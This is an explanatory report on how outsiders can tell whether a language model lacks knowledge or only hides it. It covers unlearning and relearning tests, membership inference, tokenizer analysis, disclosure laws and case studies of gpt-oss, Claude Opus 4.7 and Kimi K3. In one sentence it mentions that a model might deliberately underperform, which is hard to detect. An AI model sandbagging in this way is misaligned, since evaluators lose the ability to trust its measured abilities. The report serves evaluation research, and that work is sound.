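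It is easy to choose independent facts about birthdays, but harder in a technical subject, where one fact often implies another. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a companion post to the study, raises the related worry that a large model could guess facts that a filter had kept from it. A capable model might also work out parts of *V* from *T*. Results on specially implanted facts may also be too favourable to the developer, because Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust when a model learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in pretraining.

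If scores on *V* don't rise, the knowledge may still be there, because a method could suppress each fact separately. Restoring access to half of the facts would then do nothing for the others. But such a method would have to suppress every fact the tester might ask about, and the switches that Shone and Dunlap found suggest that unlearning usually works in a simpler way.

### How far to trust a recovery, or the lack of one

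Fast relearning is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge in a more capable model. Large models learn facts from fewer repetitions, so far too few tokens to teach O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models might be plenty for a commercial one. Related knowledge also speeds up learning. A model that knows anatomy and chemistry already has most of the vocabulary of pharmacology and can learn the rest quickly, just as Marosi and Antal's chess models learned most of a skill from games that never required it.

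A tester with no matched model can roughly correct for this by inventing facts. For the composers, the tester would train the model on equal numbers of real birthdays and birthdays of imaginary composers, repeating each equally often. The model can't have known the imaginary ones, so if it learns the real ones much faster, it probably already had some trace of them. The comparison is less fair for technical facts, because a true statement fits with the rest of what a model knows and an invented one may not, so only a large difference should count as evidence.

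Retraining can also repair general damage to a model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that had collapsed after unlearning. Further training raised its score on the target subject, but apparently by getting the whole model working again. A tester can detect this by also measuring scores on an adjacent subject and a distant one during retraining. If history improves as much as virology, the retraining has probably repaired general damage.

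The same study shows that a model may recover little even when the knowledge was not cleanly removed. Models that unlearning had barely altered recovered essentially nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had broken gained at most 1.2 points because they stayed broken. A tester who looked only at the size of the recovery could not have distinguished these models from one whose knowledge had been cleanly removed.

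Researchers disagree about whether knowledge can be cleanly removed after training. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers behind Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments, argues that probably no method can do it efficiently. According to the post, the approaches that work are to keep the model from ever learning the material, or to damage the model until the relevant structure is gone and then rebuild the rest. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, claim that their method removes knowledge without harming general performance. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design and report much less recovery of the removed knowledge than with earlier methods.

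The answer affects what an outsider can infer about the cause. If the post is right, knowledge that no retraining test recovers was most likely never in the model, which points to filtered data, dilution or a teacher that lacked it. If Sondej and Yang are right, the developer may instead have trained the model on complete data and removed the knowledge afterward. Their result still needs to be confirmed by researchers who did not design the method, especially since earlier unlearning methods also looked sound until someone tried a new test on them.

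A model might also underperform on purpose, which is still difficult to detect, according to the research review *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of December 2025*.

How much a failed attempt at elicitation should count depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose a tester thinks hidden and missing knowledge equally likely, and the test never reports hidden knowledge that isn't there. If it finds hidden knowledge 60% of the time, then after a failure the probability that the knowledge is hidden is

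(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

With a test that succeeds 90% of the time, the figure is 9%. Shone and Dunlap's answer scoring found hidden knowledge in 14 of 23 models, or 61%. Even if all 23 still had it, the first figure would be about right for that test. Few other elicitation methods have a published success rate on known cases.

With modest resources, a tester can measure how often a procedure exposes hidden knowledge. They take several open models, hide a harmless subject such as beekeeping in each by different methods, and run the whole procedure on them before testing the model in question. If the procedure exposes the beekeeping knowledge in only half of them, its failure to find knowledge in the real target is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

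## What can an outsider learn about the training data itself?

Every test described so far measures what a model can do. Knowing what the developer trained it on would help explain why it does badly at a subject, but large developers rarely publish their data. Outsiders can instead look for traces of the data in the finished model, or read what the developer discloses.

Showing that a text was in the training data is much easier than showing that it wasn't. A model that can recite a page of an obscure novel has almost certainly trained on that page, but a model that can't may have trained on it once and retained almost nothing. Anyone who claims that a developer removed virology from the training data has to show that thousands of documents were missing, many of which exist in several copies.

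### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The simplest method is to compute the model's prediction loss on the text and guess "yes" if the loss is low. But some texts, such as nursery rhymes and software licences, are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them, so researchers have tried to correct for difficulty. One correction compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

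Early papers reported good results with methods for telling whether a model was trained on a given text, but many tested them on old web pages that the model had probably seen and new ones that it couldn't have seen. A method can pass that test just by separating pages about recent events from the rest. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a range of methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a dataset whose contents are public. The methods performed poorly, and the researchers traced the apparent successes to differences, such as date, between the texts the model had seen and those it hadn't.

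*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applies methods for detecting training data to two sets of Wikipedia articles that the model had never trained on, one older and one written after 2023. The methods still told the sets apart, so they were detecting when the articles were written, not whether the model had trained on them.

Duan and colleagues blame the poor results partly on how models learn, since a model trains on most documents only a few times among billions of others. Training data is also hard to separate from other text. A news story that the developer never collected may share most of its sentences with a copy that it did collect, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists such overlap among the reasons detection is still hard.

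Stronger methods compare the model with a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without the text. If both models predict the text equally well, the text is just easy to predict. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied this approach to models with up to a billion parameters. The approach worked, but under practical conditions the detection score stayed below 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5). The study also found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to membership inference and whether the model could be made to reproduce it.

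The most careful test so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute model, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some of it with documents of their own. To choose these, they sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, then randomly picked one from each pair to insert. They used the institute's own model, which had not trained on any of the inserted copies, as the reference.

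Training once on a new document raised the probability the model gave to each of the document's tokens by about 2% on average, a small effect compared with the variation between documents. With the institute's model as the reference, the detection score was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out of training, the basic method detected only 3.8% of those included. A refined version with a separate threshold for each source detected 31.4%. Without a reference model, the score was always within 0.07 of the score expected from guessing.

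These rates make a negative result nearly worthless for a single document. Suppose 500 of 1,000 documents were in the training data, and a tester applies the basic method. It misses 481 of those 500 and correctly clears 495 of the others. The probability that an unflagged document was in the training data is therefore

481 / (481 + 495) ≈ 49%,

compared with 50% before the test. With the refined version it would be about 41%.

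### Testing a whole collection

Averaging over many documents changes the picture. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. If a tester starts with even odds and the test finds nothing, the probability that the developer used the collection falls to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17%.

By the same arithmetic, a test with 40 pairs would miss a collection less than 1% of the time, so a collection test can provide good evidence that a developer left something out.

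It is harder to show that the developer removed *everything*. If a filter catches 90% of virology papers, the average effect across the collection falls to a tenth of its size. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting the remaining papers would take roughly 1,300 pairs instead of 13.

The larger obstacle is finding comparison documents. The tester needs virology papers that the developer certainly didn't use but that otherwise resemble the suspected ones. Newer papers bring back the problem with dates. A publisher might use its unreleased drafts, if it has enough of them and they read like its published work.

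The tester also needs a close reference model. A model that the Allen Institute trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good as the exact reference, and the test needed 14 pairs, but outsiders can't repeat a commercial developer's training. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when the reference was the model from before mid-training. A developer of open models might publish that earlier version, but outsiders have no such reference for most closed models.

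Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end, though their peak was higher and they finished not far behind later ones. Text from the beginning of a much longer pretraining run may leave a fainter trace, so a negative result could mean that the papers' effect faded during training. Post-training preserved 89% of the average effect. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the method began to detect most individual documents somewhere between four and eight copies.

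### The tokenizer's merge list

Before training a model, the developer builds a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times and records the merges in order. Anyone with the tokenizer can read this list of merges, even if the model's weights are secret.

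The order reveals what was in the sample. To take invented numbers, suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand letters in English and once in German, while "en" occurs 14 times in English and 40 times in German. If a fraction *g* of the sample is German and the builder merged "th" before "en", then

30(1 − *g*) + *g* ≥ 14(1 − *g*) + 40*g*,

so *g* is at most 0.29. Each later merge adds further limits of this kind, and together they can pin the mixture down closely.

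*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) recovered known mixtures of languages, programming languages and sources with high precision. It also estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text used to train the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code.

Those figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may be a special sample or come from an older project. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so much of its merge list reflects text that OpenAI chose years earlier. A developer can also filter the corpus after building the tokenizer. The method works best on broad categories, because a subject that makes up 0.01% of the text hardly affects which pairs are merged first.

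A merge list alone can show that a language was scarce in the tokenizer's sample, but not that a filter removed virology. It is more useful when combined with the model's behaviour. If a rare word has its own token, the word was common in the tokenizer's sample. If the model handles that word as if it had rarely appeared in training, the text containing it was probably missing from the training data. Outsiders have searched gpt-oss's vocabulary for clues to its training data, but a token that was rare in training may just be left over from an older tokenizer.

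### Prediction loss by subject

When a model's weights are public, or a service gives the probability of text that the user supplies, an outsider can measure the model's loss on each subject and compare it with another model's. The comparison should use bits per byte, because the two models may split the same text into different tokens. It should also use text published after both models' training data ends, so that neither has memorised it.

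Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newer model improves on its predecessor by 0.08 bits per byte in general biology and history but by only 0.02 in virology. The shortfall in virology is

0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 bits per byte.

This works like the comparison with expected ability, except that every token counts as evidence and the model doesn't have to answer questions.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests that the method could be quite sensitive. The documents they inserted made up only 0.135% of the tokens in the mid-training stage, but the model's loss fell by about 0.06 bits per token on arXiv papers they had *not* inserted. That was almost twice the further drop from inserting a paper itself. Because training on similar papers can lower a model's loss on a paper it never saw, single documents are harder to identify, but an outsider can use the same effect to look for a missing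 subject.

This method comes closer than the other technical methods to detecting an omission, and it doesn't require a list of documents known to be absent. But it detects only that a model predicts text on a subject poorly, which can have causes other than omission. Unlearning can raise the loss on a subject that was in the training data, and post-training can shift the loss on some kinds of writing more than others. Dilution can also raise the loss on virology relative to other subjects. The method can miss the omission of rare facts, because they barely affect average loss.

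### What the law requires developers to disclose

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes its text as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The European requirement comes from the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must complete.

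| | California AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026, to systems released since 2022 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Filtering | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | Measures against illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it (giving the purpose is optional) | Whether the developer used it, and which models produced it |
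| Amounts | Number of data points, in general ranges | Total for each type of data, in three broad ranges |
| Exemptions | Systems solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies | None for open models, but models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |

California's rule on filtering is unusual because it requires developers to state its purpose, which no test of a model can reveal. But the rule requires only a "high-level summary", and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little such a summary can contain. The page covers all of OpenAI's systems together. It says that the company processes its data with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and takes steps to reduce personal information. Its only sentence on synthetic data confirms that OpenAI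 uses it.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared this page with Anthropic's and found Anthropic's more structured, but neither company named specific datasets. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, disclosed slightly more about distillation. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among the company's sources but doesn't name the teacher model.

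Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn the California law, arguing among other things that it exposes trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law (PPC Land, 2026), and xAI appealed. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected the appeals court to decide later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

The European template is more detailed, and a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it omits most of the information that would explain a missing capability. Its section on removing content covers only material that is illegal in the EU and expressly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so it doesn't cover the removal of a lawful virology paper. Developers don't have to give the proportions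 of their sources. They report the amount of text as a range, and the top range is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so removing a billion tokens on one subject would usually not change the range reported.

The Commission asks for less than a civil-society proposal, Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), which would have had developers describe their filtering methods, including the measures they used to choose a cut-off. The Commission says it balanced openness against trade secrets and meant to protect the precise way developers curate data.

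The template does have one useful question about selection. If a developer used only part of a large public dataset, it should describe its general approach to choosing that part. In its entry for large public datasets, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says only that the training data include text from Common Crawl. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that it filtered text "for quality and safety", without saying which subjects were affected or how much text was removed. Its California page does not list safety among the purposes, so someone who read only that page would not learn that OpenAI filters for it.

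OpenAI was more specific about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators. It said it also used specialised models, some from other companies, partly to add text where specialised data are scarce. If GPT-6 Astra turned out to be weak in a subject, a tester could check whether the three named models had the same weakness. A shared weakness would be consistent with GPT-6 Astra having inherited it from one of them, but also with OpenAI having applied the same filter to every model.

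The template also calls for a list of the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much of their content was used. OpenAI instead describes categories, such as research repositories and government resources. A list of names would have let outsiders check whether major medical publishers were missing.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers' own pages add little. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of each recent Claude model in a few lines on its Transparency Hub. For Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it used synthetic data from other models and several filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". "Classification" could mean a weapons filter like the one in Anthropic's published research, a quality filter, or both.

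*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scorecard, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added harder questions about data collection and covered new companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies tended to score poorly on data in all three years, and in 2025 they did so on both how they acquired data and what it contained. The 2025 edition came out before California's deadline and before European enforcement began, so it doesn't show whether either law has helped.

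### Publishing matched models

Outsiders could identify the cause most directly if the developer published scores for two matched models, one trained with the filter and one without, on the target subject, an adjacent subject and a distant one. Moonshot has published a limited comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the unfiltered model scores well on virology and the filtered one doesn't, outsiders can attribute the gap to filtering rather than to refusals or altered serving. The scores wouldn't show why the developer filtered the data, but a description of the filter often would. For example, a list of virology terms would indicate that the developer meant to remove virology, not badly written pages.

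Few developers would pay for pretraining twice to explain a gap, but Banaei and colleagues' design costs much less for changes made late in training. They started from a saved copy of OLMo 2 1B, so they repeated only 50 billion tokens of training, about 1.2% of the more than 4 trillion they would otherwise have repeated. A developer that introduced its filter or synthetic text in mid-training could do the same.

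For a filter that applies from the start of pretraining, the practical option is to train smaller models. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Training two would add about 0.01% to a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current runs. Small models may not predict a filter's effect at full size, but pairs at several sizes would show how the effect changes with size. A developer that tests its filters properly has probably trained some of these models already.

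A developer could also choose the pair, the random seed or the test that suits it best, so somebody else has to check. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do this, or a private auditor bound by confidentiality. The EU's AI Office can verify whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but the Commission says it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

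An auditor would need both models, the training records and a sample of the removed documents. Banaei and colleagues checked that their two runs differed only as claimed by comparing the inserted text with a list they had fixed in advance and having the order of the data audited after training. The Allen Institute published runs from three random seeds, so anyone can see how much two models differ by chance. An auditor could also use membership inference, because each model is a close reference for the other. A collection test should find traces of the removed documents in only one of them.

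Publishing the filter itself carries a risk. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon could read the documents that experts judged most useful for it, or train an open model on them. A precise classifier would also help someone write harmful text that it fails to detect. A keyword list is less dangerous, since O'Brien and colleagues' terms included ordinary laboratory products, but thousands of terms together could still reveal which methods matter.

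This is a reason to withhold document lists from the public, but not from a trusted auditor. It doesn't justify withholding a filter's subject, the share of text it removed, its error rates or the scores of matched models. Those details are enough to explain a low score and are of little use to an attacker. The reason also doesn't apply to quality filters. Naming the sample of good writing that a quality filter is based on wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and the only serious objection is that competitors might copy it.

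## What have outsiders established about real models?

When developers don't publish matched models, outsiders who suspect a commercial system has lost a capability usually have only the finished product and the developer's statements about it. They have still settled some questions, and the clearest example is about chess.

### Chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which turned out to play chess well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, wrote that until then a machine learning model had to be designed for games, and told the rules, to be any good at chess. A forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, put the new model at 1800 to 2000 on the Elo rating scale when correctly prompted, which is strong club level, and ChatGPT at about 1000. A rating difference of *d* points gives the stronger player an expected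 score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

A difference of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99, so the older-style model should win almost every game against ChatGPT. Both ratings are informal estimates, but the gap is so large that they don't need to be exact.

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which describes games between 13 language models and Stockfish, a chess program, at its easiest setting. Dynomight gave every model the same request. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively against Stockfish, while the other models did about as badly as one would expect. Those other models included GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that is generally much better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

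Dynomight offered four explanations:

- Large models learn chess in pretraining, and the later training that teaches them to follow instructions destroys it.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than the other models.
- Some designs of language model suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete, so a model with proportionally less chess in its data plays worse.

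The first would leave the skill hidden or damaged in the newer models, while the second and fourth would mean it was missing. The 13 models differed in all four respects at once, so it was impossible to tell from the games alone which was responsible.

In a second round of experiments, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by making extensive changes to the prompt. The older model is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it naturally continues a list of chess moves with another move. GPT-4o is a chat model and receives the same list as a user's request in a conversation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises Dynomight's conclusion that presenting the list this way greatly reduces the quality of the moves.

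The two changes that helped most were including a few examples of good answers and having GPT-4o repeat all the moves of the game so far before adding its own. Repeating the moves puts an ordinary game record directly before the new move, which recreates the conditions of a completion model. Similarly, people who fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-3.5 on chess had found that it played much better when they gave it the game as a single block of moves than when they split the moves between the two sides of a conversation.

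A handful of examples can't teach a model to play chess at this level, so GPT-4o already had the ability, and the chat format was hiding it.

This doesn't explain where the ability came from, or why other companies' open models played badly even in versions without chat training. Training data is a likely explanation for both. OpenAI's researchers wrote in an appendix to a December 2023 paper on a different subject that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. If other developers had fewer or weaker games in their data, their models may lack the skill altogether.

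The statement is about GPT-4, so applying it to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct requires a further guess. The guess is reasonable because estimates of the model's strength start at about the rating OpenAI used as its cut-off. A commenter on dynomight's blog recalled hearing that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of chess games, but couldn't name the source, so the comment adds little evidence.

An outsider who saw only the first set of results might well have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had stopped training on chess. The small gap that remained after the best prompting is still unexplained. Chat training may have weakened the models' chess ability somewhat, or a better prompt may exist. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI wanted its newer models to play badly.

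### gpt-oss

The weakness in gpt-oss looks more like missing knowledge. OpenAI released the weights of two versions in August 2025, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's model card (its published description of the models and their test results), the larger version scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's closed reasoning model o4-mini scored 81.4%. All three models did badly without web access on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult short factual questions.

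| SimpleQA (%) | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger version | 16.8 | 78.2 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss, smaller version | 6.7 | 91.4 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 75.0 | 1.6 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the two published figures, and it would include any questions the model declined. Refusals can't explain the weak recall, because even if the larger version had known the answer to every question in that column, its score would have risen only to 21.8%.

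The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a milder version of the same profile when it compared gpt-oss with six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. gpt-oss scored lowest of the seven on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with 85.5% against 87.5% to 90.2% for the others. It also came last on the same kind of exam translated into other languages, with 77.7% against 81.9% to 87.7%. But it came second on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, with 49.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4 and all the Chinese models. Some of the deficit on the translated exam is presumably due to language, since OpenAI said it had trained gpt-oss mostly on English.

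OpenAI disclosed one deliberate removal. It filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. This almost certainly does not explain the weak recall, although it is the only filtering OpenAI described in any detail. SimpleQA asks about subjects such as sport, television, politics and prizes, and a filter for weapons-related text would have to remove an enormous amount of unrelated text by mistake to eliminate those facts.

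Nobody outside OpenAI can reliably tell whether the filter weakened the capability it targeted. Wallace and colleagues' biological tests don't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published a matched model trained without the filter.

Size explains much more. OpenAI's explanation was that smaller models know less about the world and make up more answers, and its figures are consistent with this. The larger version has five to six times as many parameters as the smaller one and answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. The DeepSeek and Moonshot models that outscored the larger version on exam knowledge are several times larger still. Reasoning depends less on storing many separate facts, so a small model given a lot of reasoning practice would probably reason well but know fewer facts, whatever text it was trained on.

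Outsiders have also suggested that OpenAI trained gpt-oss largely on synthetic text. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in August 2025 that it was in effect a new member of Microsoft's Phi family. He pointed out that it had similar strengths and weaknesses, and that OpenAI had hired Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the work on Phi. The researcher Jack Morris generated millions of texts from the smaller gpt-oss model with an empty prompt and got mostly mathematics and code, with little that resembled ordinary web pages.

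Both arguments are weak. OpenAI's model does resemble the Phi models, but those are also small, so size could explain the resemblance. Morris's samples came from a model that had already had extensive post-training on reasoning problems, which would change what it writes unprompted even if its pretraining data had been entirely human. OpenAI may well have used a lot of synthetic text, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much, or that it left the model knowing fewer facts.

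Another approach was to examine the vocabulary. A model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and training tends to shrink the embeddings of tokens that never occur, so an embedding's magnitude is a rough clue to whether the token appeared in training. In October 2025, Lennart Finke used this clue to look for traces of OpenAI's data and drew attention to Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. Those phrases must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer, which gpt-oss largely shares with GPT-4o, so they show that OpenAI's web data from that period contained spam. They don't show how much of the later training data was synthetic or what the biology filter removed.

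It is well established that gpt-oss recalls few facts for a model that reasons so well. Most of the facts it can't recall are probably missing rather than hidden, because it gives wrong answers instead of refusing and because a model of its size has limited room for facts. Its size is enough to explain most of the shortfall, and synthetic data may have added to it.

### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it announced that during training it had itself "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. The statement establishes Anthropic's intent but not the result. It would be equally true if the efforts had removed half of the model's hacking ability or almost none of it.

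An outsider can look for an effect of the measures by comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. If cyber scores dip at 4.7 and recover at 4.8 while programming scores rise steadily, something specific probably happened to 4.7. If all three models have similar cyber scores, the measures may have cancelled out an improvement that better programming would otherwise have brought, or there may have been no improvement to cancel out.

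At least one independent tester has run a series of this kind. In *Pentest Tests*, raesene (2026) gives AI agents a set of Kubernetes clusters (Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines). Each cluster has a particular configuration mistake, and the agent has 15 minutes to exploit it and extract the private key that the cluster's security depends on. The tester added Opus 4.6 on March 25, 2026, Opus 4.7 on April 20 and Opus 4.8 on May 31, and gave all three the same kind of task.

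Even a clear dip in such a series would be hard to interpret. Because of the time limit, a slow service can make a model look weak. Exploiting a known configuration mistake is also close to everyday system administration, and Anthropic may have aimed its measures at something harder, such as finding new flaws in software. A scenario that all three models solve easily can't reveal a reduction.

The number of tasks matters too. ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit software flaws, has 41. Suppose the results of two successive models differ on a quarter of the tasks, which is plausible for long tasks whose outcome varies from run to run. By Miller's formula, the smallest fall that a single paired comparison would reliably detect is then

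2.8 × √(0.25 / 41) ≈ 0.22, or 22 points.

A partial reduction could easily be smaller than that.

Opus 4.7's safeguards are a further obstacle because they block some cybersecurity requests. A tester can exclude the blocked requests, but these are probably the most clearly offensive ones, where the training measures would have had the most effect. That leaves the tasks least likely to show a difference. Government testers may be able to avoid this problem. When CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated American models for a comparison with Kimi K3, they had the system-level safeguards switched off.

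Comparing Opus 4.7 with Claude Mythos Preview, a generally stronger Anthropic model from the same period, wouldn't help much either, because Mythos Preview should score higher on cyber tasks whether or not anyone had reduced Opus 4.7's abilities. Comparing Opus 4.7's cyber score with the score expected from its general capability would account for this difference, but the prediction errors are so large that only a severe reduction would stand out.

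An outsider probably couldn't have discovered the reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities without being told. The safeguards, which any user could see working, would have been a simpler explanation for a disappointing cyber score in April 2026, and a flat score would have looked like the result of an update that improved other things. Knowing about the measures makes a shortfall more believable, but measuring it would still require the version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic would have trained without those measures.

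### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a week later AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They tested it on ExploitBench and on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. ExploitBench has 41 tasks drawn from recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and its score gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open model at cyber tasks until then.

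| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 32.2 | 76.2 | 24.4 |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked (of 41) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Steps completed in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The gap is far too wide to be luck. K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, so its true success rate at running its own code is probably below 7%, compared with almost half for the leading American models. Refusals don't explain the gap either. CAISI reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards.

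The exact size of the gap is less certain. K3's hosting arrangements meant that the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens, which may have cut off a model that reasons at length. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. Irregular's separate *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests a gap. K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the company's sets of challenges, but it had no verified solutions in a harder set called FrontierCyber.

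Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3, and The Decoder suggested that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on cyber ones. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a training set made of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. K3 would then have inherited Claude's programming ability without its hacking ability, just as the student models in Lee and colleagues' experiments did not inherit the abilities their teachers had unlearned.

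This is a sensible hypothesis and the mechanism is real, but the institutes' results don't confirm it. The Decoder argues that they support it, because switching off the safeguards revealed abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service. This shows that copying would have left a gap, but a developer that had copied nothing and had done less training on finding and exploiting flaws would have got the same scores.

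The timing also limits how much of K3 could have come from Fable. raesene added Claude Fable 5 to his tests on June 10, so customers had access by then, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later. That is enough time to collect outputs for a last stage of post-training, but too little for Fable to have shaped the model from the beginning. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier, but Kratsios didn't allege that.

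A simpler explanation is that K3 lagged behind American models by about as much as Chinese models usually do. According to The Decoder, AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, and the institutes' chart has Chinese models trailing American ones since early 2025. Such a lag could explain K3's performance without any special gap in its training data.

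Knowing how far K3 fell below its expected score would help to decide between these hypotheses, but outsiders can't work this out from the published comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes the leading American models as unnamed, so outsiders can't look up their general scores and adjust for them. The distillation hypothesis, unlike the others, predicts that K3 should also be weak in other subjects that Anthropic's classifiers block, such as dangerous biology, and normal in subjects they don't block. The institutes' assessment doesn't test this prediction because it covered only cyber capabilities.

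### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot released a successor and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with much more reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that a program can check) across hundreds of subjects. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of how Moonshot reduced the hacking ability. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. It traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

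Moonshot made the cuts deliberately. The Indian Express quotes its reason, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts and published the results. That comparison was missing for gpt-oss and Opus 4.7.

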